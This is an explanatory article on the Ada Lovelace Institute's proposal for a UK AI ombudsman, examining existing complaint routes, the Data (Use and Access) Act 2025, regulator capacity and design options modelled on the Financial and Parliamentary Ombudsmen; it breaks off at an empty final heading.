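# An AI ombudsman for the UK: the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for complaints and redress

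## What the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an artificial intelligence (AI) ombudsman that would help people in the UK who are harmed when an organisation uses AI to make, or help make, a decision about them. The Institute is an independent British research body, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, whose stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. The proposal takes up about a page of its report *Regulating AI in the UK* and is the fourth of 18 recommendations on the government's plans for AI. The Institute published the recommendations on 18 July 2023, in the full report and a shorter briefing.

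A person with a complaint against an organisation can turn to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, which have different roles. An ombudsman investigates the individual complaint and decides what would be fair. The service is impartial and free to the complainant, and Parliament or a levy on the businesses in the scheme pays for it, according to the Ombudsman Association's *A Guide to Ombudsman Offices in the UK* (2025). The organisation must generally have a reasonable chance to deal with the complaint first, according to *Industry ombudsman* on nidirect, Northern Ireland's official information site. Under UK Government guidance on new schemes, ombudsmen look for a remedy that is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and need not follow the law or precedent strictly. In the public sector, they make recommendations, which public bodies normally follow. In the private sector, the decision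 binds the organisation if the complainant accepts it; otherwise the complainant can still go to court.

A regulator supervises a whole field and may treat a single complaint mainly as information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, will look at whether an organisation broke the law and may tell it to do more. But according to the ICO's *Outcomes of complaints*, it does not normally take regulatory action over individual complaints, and it cannot award compensation or make an organisation apologise. If the organisation refuses to pay, the person has to bring a claim in court, which decides the legal question and any compensation. The ICO strongly recommends getting independent legal advice first.

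Redress means putting right a harm to a person, through a corrected decision, an apology, compensation or a change of practice. Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision that affects them and have someone review it. A contestable decision can still leave a person with little redress, for example if a lender reverses its refusal of a loan but pays no compensation for the house the applicant lost in the meantime.

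### The plan the Institute was answering

In March 2023 ministers published a white paper, the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It contains five principles for the use of AI in every sector:

- safety, security and robustness, so that systems work reliably and someone keeps their risks under review
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the risk
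- fairness, which includes respect for legal rights and no unfair discrimination
- accountability and governance, with clear lines of responsibility for each system
- contestability and redress, so that people can, where appropriate, challenge a harmful decision

Ministers chose not to put the principles into law at first, because they thought rigid new requirements could hold back innovation. They asked existing regulators to apply the principles using their existing powers. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but only if monitoring showed it was needed. They also ruled out a new cross-sector AI regulator, which they thought would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of the expert regulators.

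The UK Government planned "central functions" to keep its AI framework coherent. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, assess AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments, support test environments for new products, inform businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules. Government would perform these functions at first, though ministers acknowledged that more independent delivery might have value in the longer term.

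Under the fifth principle, regulators were to clarify the existing routes for contesting a harmful AI outcome and encourage organisations to make such routes easy to find. But the government said its initial approach would create no "new routes to redress at this stage", so the principle offers very little to a person who has no existing route. Ministers seem to have been aware of this problem, since their consultation asked whether current routes were adequate and how to improve them.

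The Ada Lovelace Institute thought existing arrangements for complaints and redress were inadequate. It accepted that some sectors are well covered. In finance, for example, customers can take disputes to the free Financial Ombudsman Service. But it found no regulator with clear overall oversight of recruitment and employment, education, policing, central government functions such as benefits administration and tax fraud detection, or unregulated private businesses such as retail. Drawing on legal analysis it had commissioned from the law firm AWO, it argued that weak enforcement often leaves people dependent on the courts, which are slow and expensive.

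### Recommendation 4

In the executive summary, the Institute asks government to "explore the value of establishing an 'AI ombudsman'", both to support people affected by AI and to make harms more visible to regulators as they occur. In the detailed text, it asks government to "explore the establishment" of one, which is slightly more favourable to the idea than the summary's wording, which leaves open whether such a body is worth having at all.

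The Institute is firmer in the text under the heading, where it says there is a need for "some sort of redress or dispute resolution mechanism" in sectors that have no formal one. It is sure that the gap exists but tentative about which institution should fill it. Some of the press coverage lost that distinction. UKTN's *UK AI regulation has 'significant gaps'* (2023), published the next day, reported that the Institute had recommended "the establishment" of an ombudsman. That was not entirely wrong, because the Institute did go on to propose a pilot, but a pilot is much smaller than a permanent national body.

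The Institute proposed an ombudsman that would help people resolve their complaints, or direct them to the appropriate regulator when it could not. The ombudsman would also inform government and regulators about the kinds of AI harm people experience and whether they get redress.

The first job, "supporting individuals in resolving their complaints", is the least clear. It could mean adjudication, in which the ombudsman decides who is right and what remedy is due, or equally an advice service that helps people write to the organisation and chase a reply. An advice service would be cheaper and need far fewer powers.

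The third job fits most easily with the government's plan. Ministers wanted their monitoring to draw on a wide range of sources, including people policymakers seldom hear from, and a steady flow of complaints would be one. The Institute therefore presented the ombudsman as a complement to the central functions. However, those functions were to sit inside government, and the Ombudsman Association requires its members to be independent. The Institute did not address this difficulty. An ombudsman inside a ministry would be poorly placed to judge a complaint about a government department's own software.

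### How the body would work, according to Box 7

The report describes how the ombudsman would operate only in Box 7, a short panel. There the Institute says that ombudsmen "have worked well" in financial services and in maladministration, meaning the poor handling of a person's affairs by public bodies, but the box gives no evidence for this. A financial firm must obey an ombudsman's decision if the customer accepts it, whereas a government department receives a recommendation. Because the Institute cites both precedents, it is unclear whether it wanted the AI ombudsman's decisions to be binding.

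The Institute also argued that an AI ombudsman would give people a single point of contact. In an example from the government's own white paper, an invented firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, has software that shortlists job candidates and may discriminate against some of them. The government's answer was joint guidance for the industry from the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which oversees equality law, the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate and others. Such guidance would help the firm and might suggest complaint routes for it to offer, but a candidate wrongly rejected by the software would still have to work out which of these bodies to approach, if any. Existing schemes would not fill this gap, because the 21 listed by the Ombudsman Association each cover a sector or service, such as energy, pensions or furniture removals, rather than a technology.

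Box 7 then gives the ombudsman "a mandate to represent the individual in their capacity as citizen, consumer or worker", across a range of legal angles. The breadth makes sense, because one system can raise questions of data protection, equality and employment law together, and a person should not have to sort them before complaining. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasted this mandate with that of regulators, who have to weigh competing interests and may already hold a position on the legal or policy point at issue. But the word "represent" is a problem, because an ombudsman in the ordinary British sense is impartial between the complainant and the organisation. Businesses would have good reason to resist binding decisions from a body whose mandate was to act for the other side. Either the Institute used the word loosely, to mean that the service exists for individuals, or it wanted an advocate.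 People would probably not trust a body that tried to be both an ombudsman and an advocate in either role.

The Institute acknowledged that the ombudsman would need sector-specific knowledge, and would therefore have to work closely with each sector's existing regulators and ombudsmen. People would have a single place to bring complaints, but the ombudsman would often rely on other bodies for the knowledge needed to decide them.

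The Institute also raised the question of fairness between businesses and the public. Firms could get help with the rules from a pilot advice service run by the ICO with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group through which digital regulators coordinate. An AI "sandbox" was also planned, in which regulators would help innovators bring products to market. The Institute pointed out that nobody had proposed an equivalent for citizens seeking redress. The white paper supports this point. Ministers planned guidance for the public, but its purpose was to encourage people to take part in monitoring and revising the framework, and they did not mention helping people with complaints.

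Box 7 ends with the pilot, which the Institute called "a relatively modest investment" that could "dramatically improve redress" if it succeeded. The Institute gave no cost, sector, duration or test of success. A modest investment is plausible for a small signposting service, but much less obviously so for a body that investigates software and decides disputes.

### The recommendations on either side

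Recommendations 1 to 3 concern the standard an ombudsman needs for judging complaints. In the first, the Institute asked ministers to rethink parts of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament. The Bill would have confined most record-keeping and accountability duties to high-risk uses of personal data and limited the ICO's freedom to issue guidance. The law at the time also prohibited, with some exceptions, solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Bill would have replaced much of that prohibition with safeguards, such as a way for people to contest a decision. The quality of complaint routes would then have mattered more, because more of the protection would have come after a decision was made.

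Recommendation 2 called for a review of people's rights under data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, and for new legislation where those rights fall short. Recommendation 3 called for a single public statement of the protections people can expect when they deal with AI. One model for this statement was the White House's "AI Bill of Rights", which has no legal force of its own.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that Recommendations 1 to 4 together offered a route to "the minimum viable standard of protection", but the recommendations depend on one another less than this suggests. British ombudsmen decide what is fair and reasonable, so a pilot could begin before any review of rights had finished. The public statement would probably help the pilot most, since people are more likely to complain when they know what they are entitled to.

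In Recommendation 5, the Institute asked government to set out how the five principles would apply where no regulator is clearly responsible. It said ministers could widen the remits of existing regulators or consider a "backstop regulator", linked to the AI ombudsman, to implement and enforce the principles in sectors without comprehensive regulation. The ombudsman would deal with the rejected candidate's complaint, while the backstop regulator could act against the recruitment firm's general practice. The Institute doubted that the ICO and the EHRC could play the backstop role without significant new resources. It did not explain whether "linked" meant a shared office, a duty to pass on evidence or something else. A backstop regulator would also have been much more like the new AI regulator that ministers had just ruled out than the ombudsman would.

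### What the public wanted

The Institute supported its case with a November 2022 survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision.

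A second wave surveyed 3,513 people in October and November 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that the share choosing laws and regulations had risen to 72%, and that 65% chose procedures for appealing decisions made by AI. The waves are not exactly comparable, because the first covered Great Britain and the second the whole UK, as Modhvadia notes in slides on the two datasets (*How do people feel about AI?*). But both show majority support for a way to appeal. Neither figure measures support for an ombudsman, and many of these respondents might be satisfied with a right to have the same organisation look again.

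In 2024, only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. An ombudsman that learns of harm through complaints would hear little about systems that people do not know exist, and this is where the Institute wanted more visibility. The harms that people most often reported encountering were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), although many were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. In such cases there may be no identifiable organisation to complain about. The phrase "people affected by AI" covers both deepfake victims and rejected job applicants, but a conventional ombudsman could do much more for the applicants.

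### What the proposal leaves undecided

The Institute asked for exploration and a pilot, and did not claim to have a finished design. Anyone drafting a plan would still have to settle the following:

- Whether the body adjudicates complaints or only advises and signposts, and whether it acts for the complainant or stands impartially between the parties.
- What powers it has to obtain documents, or access to an AI system, from an organisation that refuses.
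- Which remedies it can order or recommend, and whether its decisions bind anyone.
- Its legal basis. Parliament could create it by statute, organisations could join voluntarily, or government could run it alongside the central functions.
- Who pays. A levy is simple when the members of an industry are known, but users of AI are spread across the whole economy.
- Which complaints count. The summary justifies the ombudsman by the cost and difficulty of redress in general, while the detailed text limits it to sectors with "no formal mechanisms", a phrase that needs defining when courts are formally open to everyone.
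- Whether the complaint lies against the organisation that used the system, the company that built it, or both.
- How it divides work with existing ombudsmen and regulators, and who decides when a case falls between them.
- Where to run the pilot, for how long, and what result would justify a permanent body.

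## Where a person harmed by an AI decision can complain now

In a 2023 study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the law firm AWO examined the existing complaint routes by asking five questions about each of three invented cases. In the first, an AI system manages a worker's shifts. In the second, a lender's system analyses a mortgage applicant's biometric data, such as measurements of the face or voice. In the third, a benefits claimant comes to harm by relying on a chatbot that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs to advise applicants.

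| Question | Worker | Mortgage applicant | Benefits claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose duties in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Does the person have a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

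The ratings are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, so they cannot tell us how often real complaints fail.

### The worker

The employer has duties under the UK GDPR (the main data protection law) and the Equality Act. AWO found that these duties do not cover all the harms in the scenario and would not stop the employer using the system. The ICO and the EHRC would enforce the duties, but AWO thought both had too little information, power and money to be likely to prevent the harms. Employment law gives the worker a right to a statement of pay, which is some help in discovering the harm.

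A worker harmed by an AI decision has the most difficulty getting redress afterwards. For a breach of data protection law, the worker has to bring a civil claim. Discrimination and dismissal claims go to an employment tribunal, but they depend on the worker having a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, or the right employment status. If the system only makes the job worse, for example with erratic shifts, the worker may have no claim.

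The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript of evidence from three regulators, includes a similar real case. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He found it very hard to find any route to redress other than court, and could afford to go to court only because the EHRC supported him. This is a single case, but it suggests that even a worker with a good discrimination claim may need outside money to pursue it.

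### The mortgage applicant

The mortgage applicant is much better protected. Lenders must follow the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, as well as data protection and equality law. AWO thought these rules together might not allow the lender to use the system as described. It also expected the FCA to regulate more effectively than the ICO or the EHRC, because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. Designated consumer bodies can also make "super-complaints" to the FCA about practices that harm consumers in general.

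If the harm happens anyway, the applicant can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Institute's table describes this route as free "with need for legal representation", apparently a misprint for "without", since AWO rated the route practical.

But the applicant would first have to suspect that an analysis of their face or voice contributed to their rejection, and they would probably know only the result. AWO thought the system's opaque logic would make the harm especially difficult to identify, even if the applicant used their rights to information under the UK GDPR.

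### The benefits claimant

AWO thought the UK GDPR probably did not prohibit the chatbot. Government guidance on how public bodies use AI was not binding, and nobody monitored whether they followed it. Enforcement would depend entirely on the ICO, which AWO said took a light-touch approach to public bodies.

The claimant can still seek compensation through the DWP's voluntary scheme for maladministration and, if unhappy with the result, go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. Claimants also have a right to appeal against benefit decisions, but someone whom the chatbot wrongly told not to apply would have no decision to appeal. AWO also warned that the DWP scheme might not fully compensate losses that follow from the original mistake. For instance, a claimant who fell behind on rent while a benefit was missing might recover the benefit but not the cost of losing the home.

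### What another complaints body could add

AWO rated redress as practical in the two cases that an existing ombudsman covers, and impractical for the worker, who has no ombudsman. This supports the Institute's argument for a new body, at least in employment. An ombudsman could help the worker with cost, and might also be able to deal with a badly run shift system that broke no law, because ombudsmen decide what is fair and reasonable.

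The case for an AI ombudsman to cover benefits is weaker. The Institute listed benefits administration among the areas with no clear regulator, but AWO found a practical route to redress. The Parliamentary Ombudsman can already hear these complaints, though an AI ombudsman might understand the chatbot better.

AWO also rated the chance of discovering and proving the harm as poor in both cases where redress was practical, so a new complaints service would address only part of the problem.

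### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Institute had asked AWO to assume that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill as it then stood. But the bill fell in May 2024, when the general election ended the session, and the new government introduced a replacement that autumn. Campaigners had many of the same objections to the new bill. In a briefing for MPs, *The Data Use and Access Bill*, delli Santi (2025) complained that it "(still)" removed important protections against automated decisions. It became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

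The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and its rules on complaints on 19 June 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. The old law still applies to decisions taken before 5 February.

**Automated decisions.** The old prohibition on significant, solely automated decisions had exceptions for those that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent, according to the text in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation that makes such a decision using personal data must:

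- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention from the organisation
- let them contest the decision

Tighter restrictions remain for "special category" data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, for other data, the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

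The safeguards would give the three people limited help. The worker would have to show that the changes to their shifts were significant enough to qualify. That seems plausible for someone who loses most of their hours, but not for someone who gets an unwanted Saturday shift. The safeguards do not apply if a manager has meaningful involvement in setting the rota. Delli Santi had recommended extending the old right to partly automated decisions, but the Act's safeguards apply only to solely automated ones.

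The tighter rules for special category data may not protect the mortgage applicant. Biometric data falls into that category only when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely, and a lender that analyses a voice to estimate the risk of default may not be doing that. The rules could still apply if the analysis revealed the applicant's health or ethnic origin. The benefits claimant probably gets nothing from the new safeguards, because a chatbot that gives advice has not made a decision.

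Even when the safeguards apply, the human who intervenes works for or on behalf of the organisation that made the decision. The Act lets people contest these decisions, but it does not provide an independent person to settle the dispute.

**Complaints to the organisation.** Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, every organisation that controls personal data must now have an internal procedure for data protection complaints. Organisations had no explicit duty to maintain one before the Act, according to DLA Piper's *New complaints handling rules under DUAA take effect on 19 June 2026* (2026). An organisation must make complaining easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge a complaint within 30 days. It must then make appropriate enquiries and tell the person the outcome "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed deadline for this.

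The right covers employers, as Littler's *Key Provisions of Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* points out, so the worker now has a free first step. But it applies only to suspected breaches of data protection law, so it does not cover a complaint that the shifts are unfair. The Act says that a person "may" complain to the organisation. It does not say that they must do so before going to the ICO.

Ministers can now require organisations to report the number of these complaints to the ICO. According to Osborne Clarke's *Data protection and privacy regulation*, the ICO will use complaint volumes and trends to identify possible problems and decide whether to intervene. This resembles the Institute's idea of using complaints to reveal harm, but the number alone would not separate complaints about AI from those about other matters, such as marketing emails.

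Most of AWO's findings still seem to hold after these changes. The duties that apply in advance may be slightly stronger than AWO assumed, because the abandoned bill would have removed the requirement to assess the impact of high-risk data use. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, still described such assessments as a requirement in February 2026. Discovery may also become a little easier for people subject to significant, solely automated decisions. But the worker still has to go to a court or tribunal for compensation, and the two existing ombudsmen still provide the practical routes in the other cases.

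AWO has since studied advanced AI assistants, including the latest chatbots, for the Institute, with similar results. The Institute concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The law firm Wiggin summarises the reason as a patchwork of laws not designed for this technology. The DWP claimant is at least dealing with a public body that has a compensation scheme.

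### How much the regulators and courts can do

AWO concluded in 2023 that it was unrealistic to expect the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably from AI harms. It said that they lacked powers, resources and sources of information, and that they "have not always made full use of the powers they have".

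Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC's budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions, and had stayed there since. She called this a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase in the next financial year. The government had said it would discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC. She was less worried about powers, because the EHRC already has the power to demand evidence about a system that may discriminate but lacks the capacity to use it. This differs from the Institute's 2023 report, which identified a lack of enforcement powers as the problem. If Stephenson is right, more money would help the EHRC sooner than new legislation would.

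Malcolm likewise told the committee that the ICO had sufficient powers. He said that because it covers the whole economy, it has to put its resources where they can have the most impact. On 5 February 2026, the day after the hearing, the ICO gained powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports on a system at the provider's expense. These powers could help it establish what went wrong inside an AI system, which an individual can rarely do.

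The ICO may not use them. In 2024–25 it issued two fines under the UK GDPR, totalling £3.8 million, compared with three totalling £13 million the year before, according to Decision Marketing's *Lawmakers urged to act on ‘severe’ failings of the ICO*. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, Erdos (2025) contrasts this record with Germany and Spain, where regulators take many hundreds of formal actions each year, often in response to complaints, and argues that the ICO is moving further away from regular enforcement. Fines are an imperfect measure of redress because they do not compensate anyone, but an organisation that does not expect enforcement has less reason to settle a complaint.

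The benefits claimant has particular reason to worry because their complaint is about a public body. Open Rights Group's *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024) accuses the ICO of being reluctant to act against public bodies, even over simple failures such as councils and police forces taking too long to give people copies of their own data. Open Rights Group campaigns for stronger enforcement, so it is not neutral, but AWO had made a similar criticism. These delays also make harm harder to prove, because the records may be the only evidence a person can get.

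The remaining option is to go to court. Participants in a workshop held by the Institute said that underfunding and backlogs in courts and tribunals often put redress beyond the public's reach. In October 2025, the Institute's Michael Birtwistle gave evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Citing AWO's analysis, he said that the mechanisms for exercising data rights and human rights "will not function in most cases for most people", and that claims were very expensive and unlikely to succeed. He expected the new rules on automated decisions to make the problem worse as more organisations adopted them.

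Birtwistle was talking about data rights and human rights, and on that reading his claim fits AWO's analysis fairly well. AWO rated redress as practical in two of its three scenarios, but the practical routes go through ombudsmen. In that analysis, people get help where a complaints scheme exists and much less from general legal rights, though three scenarios are too few to establish what happens to most people.

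The witnesses also differed on whether anything escapes regulation. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not immediately think of an AI matter that none of the three regulators covered, though he said some chatbots and image generators fell at or beyond the edge of Ofcom's remit. Birtwistle had told the committee that there were no regulators in employment, recruitment or large parts of the public sector. Both can be right, because the ICO can look at personal data in any workplace and the EHRC at discrimination, but neither is responsible for whether an AI system treats the workforce decently.

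### Finding out about the harm

People often learn about government AI systems from campaigners rather than from the government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that the campaign group Privacy International had uncovered the DWP's use of an algorithm in 2019. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty has since argued that without more transparency, nobody can properly assess whether the DWP's systems are lawful or discriminatory. If specialist organisations have to investigate to find this out, an individual claimant has little chance of doing so.

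People can notice some harms and complain about them without knowing that AI was involved. Stephenson gave the example of HMRC, the tax authority, which used AI to look for people who had kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, she said, the people had not left permanently. Some might have come home across the Irish land border, and others might never have taken their flight. A parent whose benefit stopped for this reason would soon notice and could complain. The mortgage applicant has much less evidence of a problem, because a refusal based on biometric data looks like any other refusal. And if a claimant believes the chatbot, they will see no reason to complain.

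## Design choices, tested against existing ombudsmen

The Ada Lovelace Institute's two precedents for an AI ombudsman, the Financial Ombudsman Service and the Parliamentary Ombudsman, differ on almost every point its proposal leaves open.

### The Financial Ombudsman Service

A customer complains first to the firm, which generally has eight weeks to reply. A customer who is unhappy with the reply, or gets none, can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, normally within six months of the firm's final answer. A case handler investigates and sends both sides an initial assessment, which settles most cases. Either side can reject it and ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An ombudsman could award up to £445,000 for complaints brought in 2025–26 about events since April 2019, and the limit rises with inflation.

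Firms pay for the service through an annual levy and a fee for most cases, whoever wins. The service received about 306,000 new complaints in 2024–25.

The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". Ministers came to think this gave it too much discretion and let it act as a "quasi-regulator". Under the plans in the UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), the ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly on any part of a complaint where it had met the relevant FCA rules. It would also have to refer to the FCA any ambiguous rules and any issues that could affect many other people. Customers would generally have ten years to complain. Some consumer groups objected, saying the existing test lets the ombudsman fit a decision to the person's circumstances.

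These changes need an Act of Parliament. The government's Financial Services and Markets Bill, now before the Commons, could include them, but the long title on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page is too general to show whether it does. The service can change some of its own rules sooner. In August 2026 it set out a new registration stage for complaints and new powers to dismiss some cases, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026).

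The reforms could weaken the mortgage applicant's position. If the lender's use of biometric data complied with the relevant FCA rules, the ombudsman would have to find that the lender had acted fairly on that part of the complaint. The reforms are also a warning for an AI ombudsman. Ministers have just decided to restrain the financial ombudsman's discretion, which they could do by tying its fairness test to a long rulebook. No comparable rulebook covers software that sets shifts, so an ombudsman for that field would have more discretion than the financial ombudsman.

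### The Parliamentary Ombudsman

The Parliamentary Ombudsman's office has been called the Public Service Ombudsman since 1 October 2026. Its powers have not changed, and it covers the NHS in England and more than 300 government departments and public bodies, according to its *A new name for a new chapter* (2026).

A complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman about a government department has to come through an MP. The ombudsman then considers whether there was maladministration, whether it caused the person an injustice, and what would put that right. Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) records that when the government was asked in early 2026 to drop the MP requirement, it replied that the requirement helps backbenchers hold ministers to account.

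Public bodies normally follow the office's recommendations, but the DWP has refused to in a very large case. In 2018 the office began investigating how the DWP had told women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. It found that maladministration had delayed letters to them by 28 months, according to the UK government's *Government’s new decision* (2026). It also found that the six women whose complaints it examined had lost opportunities to make informed decisions, but had suffered no direct financial loss. It proposed £1,000 to £2,950 for each of them, and a remedy for others who had suffered the same injustice.

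Ministers accepted there had been maladministration and apologised for the delay, but in December 2024 they refused to pay compensation. In November 2025 they agreed to reconsider, because officials had left relevant research out of their advice, but they refused again on 29 January 2026. They argued that most of the women already knew the pension age was changing, that many would not have read or acted on an earlier letter, and that a scheme to identify those who had lost out would be impractical.

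The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) has gone back to court. In August 2026 its claim was still waiting for a judge's permission to proceed, according to WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026). WASPI says winning would only make ministers reconsider, because the court cannot order compensation. On 19 October ministers simply referred to their January decision in an answer, the UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026). The next day they put the legal costs of the continuing case at about £120,000 plus VAT, in the UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026).

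The recommendations may still have influenced practice. The DWP published an action plan in June 2026 that includes letters to people approaching the new pension age of 67, as mallowstreet's *Waspi offers to settle out of court amid judicial review claim* reports.

The same department runs the chatbot in AWO's third case. It would probably follow a recommendation to compensate one misled claimant. If the chatbot had given thousands of people the same wrong answer, ministers would have a strong financial reason to refuse. They could again argue that many of those people would have acted the same way if they had been given the right answer.

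### Which complaints, and what to do with them

A body confined to sectors without an ombudsman would duplicate less work and need fewer kinds of expertise, but a body for every sector would give people the single point of contact the Institute wanted. Some sectors that look well covered also have gaps. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told an FCA review of AI that it cannot consider complaints about financial "advice" from unregulated AI platforms.

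A compromise would be to signpost complaints from every sector and adjudicate only those that no existing ombudsman covers. Signposting needs little more than trained staff, a phone line and good relations with other bodies, and it would produce a record of the harms people report. Adjudication costs more and needs a legal basis, but it can end the dispute.

Suppose the worker in AWO's shift-management case loses half their hours after the employer installs the software. An adviser at a signposting body would tell them to ask for their personal data and use the employer's data protection complaints procedure. If that failed, the adviser could direct them to the ICO, or to an employment tribunal if they suspected discrimination. But if the software had broken no data protection law and the worker had no discrimination claim, the adviser could explain the worker's position but would have nowhere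 to send them, and their hours would stay cut.

An adjudicating body could then ask the employer for the rotas, the software's settings and any record of a manager's involvement, and assess whether the cut was fair and reasonable. It might tell the employer to restore the hours, pay for lost shifts or have a manager review future rotas. The decision would not stop other employers using the same software, and it could not settle the worker's employment status in law. The ombudsman would also have to decide what makes a rota fair, with few published standards to rely on.

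### Remedies and evidence

Binding decisions make sense for private employers, who would otherwise have a reason to refuse an expensive remedy. They also increase the pressure for safeguards. In the government's consultation on the Financial Ombudsman Service, some industry respondents asked for a formal right to appeal against its final decisions. An ombudsman could start issuing advisory decisions without legislation, and employers would find them less threatening, but a worker whose employer ignored one would again have to consider going to a tribunal.

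The existing division between private firms and public bodies is a reasonable starting point. A pilot could bind employers who volunteer by contract, though they would probably not be the ones with the worst systems.

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes a case in which Finnish police used facial recognition software without proper safeguards. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and that the software company erase their data. Despite its name, that office is Finland's data protection regulator, so the case supports giving a regulator strong powers more than it supports an ombudsman in the British sense.

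Any adjudicator would need evidence from inside the organisation. Both existing ombudsmen can legally require documents, but that power is of limited use if nobody recorded how the system reached its result. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA to set clear expectations that firms will explain to it, and to the customer, how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wants clarity on what records firms should keep. A new ombudsman covering employers would need this help more than the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is already established and has a specialist regulator behind it.

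An AI ombudsman could have its own power to inspect systems, which would be thorough but require technical staff. It could instead ask the ICO to use its new power to require technical reports, although the ICO has other priorities. A cheaper option is a rule that an organisation unable to explain a decision risks losing the complaint. That would give employers a reason to keep records, and the investigator could often decide without examining the software. But the rule could be harsh on a small employer whose supplier refuses to explain the product.

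### Who pays, and where the body sits

General taxation is the simplest way to fund a pilot, because nobody has to identify the users of AI first. But it exposes the body to spending cuts and makes taxpayers cover the cost of disputes that businesses cause. A levy puts the cost on the organisations concerned. Most organisations that handle personal data already pay an annual fee to the ICO, so Parliament could add a small charge to that. Case fees would fall on the organisations that attract complaints, but a firm might then settle a weak complaint because defending it would cost more.

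Pi and Proctor say existing ombudsmen could build the necessary expertise themselves or work closely with new, specialised AI ombudsmen. Existing ombudsmen have staff, legal powers and some public recognition. For the mortgage applicant and the benefits claimant, a small team of AI specialists shared between the two existing ombudsmen would probably achieve more than a third ombudsman.

The UK also already has many ombudsmen, and they are difficult to reorganise. The Institute for Government describes England's public service ombudsmen as held back by outdated powers and structures. A bill drafted in 2016 to merge them never passed. Kirkham, in *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Parliamentary and Health Services Ombudsman*, argues that reform stalled because the current model, which focuses on individual complainants, suits recent governments' approach to administrative justice. A new AI ombudsman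 covering all sectors would add another jurisdictional boundary to a system that governments have already failed to simplify.

The overlap objection is much weaker for employment. The worker has no ombudsman whose remit Parliament could widen, so someone would have to create the service, either as a new body or as a new division of an existing one.

### Individual or group complaints

A service for individuals is easier to run and gives each complainant an answer about their own case. But some AI harms are hard to recognise from a single case. Pi and Proctor give the example of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked isolated, and the pattern was visible only across the group.

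An ombudsman could accept complaints from unions or charities on behalf of a group. It could also investigate on its own initiative, as the ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland already can. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Ombudsman Review*, a November 2026 update on its study of public sector ombudsmen, says the evidence suggests this power has clearly helped to uncover maladministration affecting vulnerable people who might not complain. The Ombudsman Association (2026) supports extending such powers. The Commission also warns that wider investigations could divert resources from ordinary cases. It will publish its final report in February.

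Own-initiative powers would suit AI especially well, since one faulty setting can affect everyone whose case the system handles. Remedies for a large group are harder, as the pension case shows. An AI ombudsman might do best to investigate the pattern, decide the complaints it has received, and refer the question of mass compensation to a regulator or Parliament.

### Advocate or adjudicator

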